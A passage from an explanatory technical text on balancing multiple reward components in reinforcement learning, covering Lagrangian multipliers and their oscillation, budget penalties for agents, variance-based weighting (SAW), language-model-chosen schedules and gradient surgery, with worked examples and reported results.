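| 2 | 1.92 | 71 / 29 | 5.39 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 75.2 / 24.8 | 4.98 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 75 / 25 | 5.00 | 1.73 |

The format score starts 1.84 below the threshold, so the multiplier rises by 0.92. The score then exceeds the threshold by 0.39, and the multiplier falls by 0.19.

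The final multiplier is the shadow price of the threshold. Raising the required format score slightly above 5 would reduce the correctness term by about 1.73 points for each extra point of format. The rule of equal marginal returns also holds, since one more unit of effort returns 0.173 on either component when format has a weight of 1.73. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. A designer who finds the loss of correctness too large can lower the threshold.

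### Multipliers that overshoot

With a step size of 4 instead of 0.5, the multiplier in the example goes from 1 to 8.4, then to 0, 20 and 0.4, and the effort on format swings between almost nothing and almost everything.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why such swings are common. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it rises as long as the cost is above the limit and peaks only when the cost has come back down to it. By then the multiplier is too high, and it pushes the cost well below the limit before falling again. A multiplier that changes more slowly is safer in theory, and proofs of convergence rely on one, but the agent may then break the limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

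Stooke and colleagues add two terms from control engineering to the update, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. In one simulated robot task, the cost oscillated throughout training with the ordinary update, while the new update damped the oscillations and kept the cost within the limit. But the extra terms have to be tuned. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, warns that the multiplier oscillates if the term for the current violation is too strong and reacts slowly if it is too weak. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that a controller that also estimates external disturbances reduces oscillation, though only in simulations.

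A dent in the Pareto front can make the policy swing between extremes no matter which controller adjusts the multiplier. In the earlier example with returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), suppose the designer wants to maximize the first component while keeping the second at 4 or more. The agent always maximizes a weighted sum, so it chooses (10, 0) when the second component's multiplier is below 1 and (0, 10) when it is above 1, but never (4, 4). The multiplier keeps crossing 1, so the final policy depends on when training stops.

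### Thresholds out of reach

If no policy can meet a threshold, the multiplier keeps rising. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the accumulated violation grows rapidly when the limit is very tight and the starting policy is unsafe, and replaces this running sum with a weighted average. Designers can also cap the multiplier, but then the cap, not the threshold, determines how the agent divides its effort.

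A measurement error can make an easy limit impossible to meet. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small vision-language model to refuse harmful requests, with limits of 10% on harmful answers and 10% on refusals of harmless requests. The scoring model measured the refusal rate as 18% on a set of answers where the true rate was 2%. To meet the limit as measured, the true rate would have had to be −6%. The multiplier on refusals therefore rose to between 1.5 and 3.0, which pushed the model to answer more requests even though it was refusing almost no harmless ones.

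On test prompts, 8.9% of answers were harmful after ordinary GRPO without limits, and 7.6% with them. When Han corrected the scores used for the penalties and multipliers with a few hundred labelled examples, the share fell to 4.8%. Scores that are too low can instead wrongly reduce a limit's weight to zero, which switches it off, even when they rank answers well. In a test with a different scoring model, Han deliberately shrank the scores without changing how they ranked the answers. The multipliers fell to zero in all three runs, and 12.2% of answers were harmful, no fewer than without limits.

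### Keeping the multiplier in the update

GRPO can cancel a multiplier just as it cancels a fixed weight. For a harmful request, Han's basic reward is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the answer gives harmful help. The penalty subtracts another λp, where λ is the multiplier, so the total is 1 − (1 + λ)p. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the factor 1 + λ, so the update is the same for any multiplier. When Han trained this way with the corrected scores, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, and 10.2% of answers were still harmful.

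One solution is to skip the division. Another, which Girgis and colleagues prefer, is to normalize each component before applying its multiplier. They show that when GRPO normalizes the sum instead, changing one multiplier also changes every other component's influence, because all the components share a denominator.

They tested both versions on school mathematics problems, maximizing brevity and setting thresholds for correctness, format and giving a whole number as the answer. The table gives the share of correct answers and the average length:

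| Qwen2.5 model | GDPO | Multipliers, scores added first | Multipliers, scores normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 62.9%, 297 tokens | 64.0%, 247 tokens | 71.2%, 293 tokens |
| 3 billion | 77.0%, 330 tokens | 75.1%, 335 tokens | 80.2%, 350 tokens |
| 7 billion | 76.8%, 127 tokens | 73.1%, 120 tokens | 88.7%, 257 tokens |

With the largest model, GDPO made answers very short but lowered accuracy a lot, and the thresholds prevented this. A lower weight on length might have prevented it too, so the comparison does not show that learned multipliers work better than well-chosen fixed weights.

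Girgis and colleagues tried hand-set weights in a driving simulation, putting 80% of the weight on staying within the drivable area, the starting model's main weakness. On real scenes, the overall driving score was 0.651 before reinforcement learning, 0.623 with these fixed weights and 0.774 with multipliers. But with multipliers, the car stayed within the drivable area in only 92.8% of scenes, short of the 99% threshold, and progress along the route fell from 0.836 to 0.796.

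Han compared fixed and learned weights more directly by taking the fixed weights from a constrained run. In that run, the multiplier on harm peaked at 2 and ended at about 1.42, and 7.6% of test answers were harmful. Fixing the weight at 2 from the start gave 8.1%, not a significant difference. Fixing it at 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as having no limits. A fixed weight can match a learned one, but the final multiplier may be the wrong weight to copy. These comparisons used one training run each.

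### Learned and fixed penalties for overspending

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, published in October 2026, compares ten ways of teaching an agent to stay within a budget. The agents either write code to operate simulated apps or move through a small grid world. Each prompt states a budget of steps, tokens or software calls. The agent earns 1 point for success.

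Two of the ten rewards include a learned penalty for going over budget. It comes from a constraint that at most 5% of rollouts may overspend, and in the larger model's training it changes after each update by

0.06 × (p − 0.05),

where p is the share of rollouts that overspent. If they all do, the penalty rises by 0.057. Each budget size has its own penalty, so the agent can't make up for overspending on tight budgets by staying within generous ones. When used alone, the learned penalty is capped at 1, which it can reach after 18 updates. The cap ensures that a success over budget never scores below a failure within it.

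The researchers measured how often each agent succeeded within budget and how far it fell short of the best method at that budget. The average gaps over eight settings include:

| Treatment of overspending | Type | Gap to the best method, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty, plus one that grows with the excess | Both | 2.9 |
| Success over budget earns nothing | Fixed | 3.3 |
| S-shaped penalty that starts at the budget | Fixed | 3.8 |
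| Any overspending earns −1 | Fixed | 6.0 |
| Learned penalty alone | Learned | 7.5 |
| Penalty that grows in proportion to the excess, alone | Fixed | 14.0 |

The learned penalty alone did worse than giving no reward for a success that went over budget, which is a form of conditioned reward. When every rollout in a group overspends, the conditioned reward gives no training signal, but a penalty that grows with the excess still separates small overruns from large ones. This may explain why combining the two did so much better than using either alone.

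Most of these figures come from one training run per method and setting. When the researchers repeated one method, results at some budgets differed by about ten points between runs, so the order of the first three rows means little. The learned penalty also guarantees nothing once it reaches its cap, and a strict budget still requires a cutoff.

### Weights that follow the stage of training

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, change the weights without any thresholds. Their method assumes that a component has more to teach while its scores still vary a lot relative to their average. At every training step, it does the following:

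1. It collects each component's scores over the whole batch, and shifts any scale that includes negative numbers so that the lowest possible score is just above zero.
2. It divides each component's standard deviation by its mean, which gives the coefficient of variation.
3. It divides each coefficient by the sum of all the coefficients, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. With GRPO, it multiplies the scores by these weights before adding them. With GDPO, it multiplies the normalized scores instead, and scales the weights up by the number of components.

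Suppose 90% of rollouts are correct and 20% have the right format. The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) are 0.33 and 2. Scaling these to sum to 1 gives correctness a weight of 0.14 and format a weight of 0.86.

He and colleagues tested SAW on the tool-calling task that Liu and colleagues used for GDPO. With equal weights under GRPO, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps. The format score stayed near zero while correctness was rising and improved only afterwards. So agents don't always learn format first, even though it looks like the easier component. The wider scale for correctness (−3 to 3, against 0 to 1 for format) probably contributed to this order. With SAW, format rose sharply once correctness had levelled off, and reached a plateau sooner than with equal weights.

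The final results include a second task, summarizing posts from the website Reddit, in which a language model scored quality and conciseness. The table also shows weights derived from gradients, which belong to the last family of methods:

| Training | Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | Tool calling, 3 billion | Summaries, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal weights | 32.6% | 36.3% | 18.20 |
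| GRPO, gradient-based weights | 33.4% | 35.6% | 18.76 |
| GRPO, SAW | 33.5% | 36.4% | 18.80 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 33.8% | 35.6% | 18.80 |
| GDPO, gradient-based weights | 33.9% | 36.4% | 18.94 |
| GDPO, SAW | 34.0% | 36.6% | 19.07 |

SAW beat equal weights every time, but by at most about one percentage point in tool calling. Each figure is an average of four evaluations, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. SAW adds less than 3% to training time.

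The coefficient of variation is an imperfect sign of what the agent can still learn. For a pass-or-fail component with pass rate p, it equals √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. A component that the model satisfies 1% of the time therefore gets about ten times the weight of one it satisfies half the time, even if the model cannot improve on the first. The coefficient also depends on the lowest possible score. If a designer extends a scale downwards to allow for a rare, severe penalty, the shift raises the mean and the component loses weight. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that they tested only two components at a time.

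Weights that follow progress can also drift away from the designer's priorities. SAW accounts for those priorities by multiplying its own weights by the designer's. In the example with pass rates of 90% and 20%, a designer who gives correctness three times the priority of format still ends up with weights of 0.43 for correctness and 0.86 for format, so format counts twice as much.

### Rules chosen by a language model

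A designer can also let a language model choose the schedule, as in *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025). Before training began, GPT-4o wrote a set of formulas for calculating the weights. Every 100 rounds of training, it received the robot's recent returns on each component and picked one formula. The robot had a separate value head for each component, and the chosen formula set the weight on each head's advantages.

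This method averaged 6.5% more reward than ordinary PPO across six simulated tasks, including walking, flying and handling objects. Part of the gain came from an extra reward component that GPT-4o also wrote. Without it, the average gain was about 4.3%. Picking formulas at random did about 1.6% worse than PPO on average, and letting GPT-4o set the weights directly did about 1.9% worse. The choice of formula therefore seems to matter, and GPT-4o was better at choosing formulas than at setting the weights itself.

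One of the formulas weights each component in proportion to its average return, so components on which the robot already does well get more weight. SAW tends to give such components less weight. Both approaches improved on their baselines, which suggests that no single schedule suits every task. When a language model switches between such formulas, the designer can't easily tell which trade-off the agent is learning.

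### Altering updates that conflict

Gradient methods look at the direction in which each component would change the policy. One of them, gradient surgery, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, removes from each update the part that directly opposes another. If the updates g₁ and g₂ have a negative dot product, the first becomes

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂,

and the second changes in the same way.

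Suppose the update for correctness is (1, 0) and the update for brevity is (−2, 2). Their dot product is −2. The correctness update becomes (0.5, 0.5), the brevity update becomes (0, 2), and their sum is (0.5, 2.5). For a small step, the change in each component is proportional to the dot product of the step and that component's original update:

| Method | Combined update | Change in correctness | Change in brevity | Total |
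|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 2) | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Gradient surgery | (0.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Correctness has priority | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last row follows the rule that Munn and colleagues used for robots, which changes only the lower-priority update. Both methods stop correctness from falling, but they raise the total more slowly than training on the plain sum does. The slower gain is a drawback if the weighted sum accurately describes what the designer wants.

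Gradient surgery can also make the weights irrelevant. If the updates for correctness and brevity are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), they point in opposite directions, so the method removes both and training stops. Simply adding them would have gained three times as much correctness as it lost in brevity. Raising the weight on correctness doesn't help, because the directions stay the same. Another problem is that each update is estimated from a limited number of rollouts, so random errors can make compatible components seem to conflict or hide a real conflict.

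The gradient-based weights in He and colleagues' experiments come from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. The method calculates each component's gradient separately and gives more weight to components whose gradients agree with the overall direction, but it doesn't remove conflicts. It beat equal weights in five of the six comparisons, and SAW slightly outperformed it in all six.

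However, equal weights are a weak baseline, so these results don't show whether gradient methods beat well-tuned fixed weights. The extra gradients also made each training step take 2.6 to 2.9 times as long. A designer could train the model with two sets of fixed weights in the time one such run takes and keep the better one.
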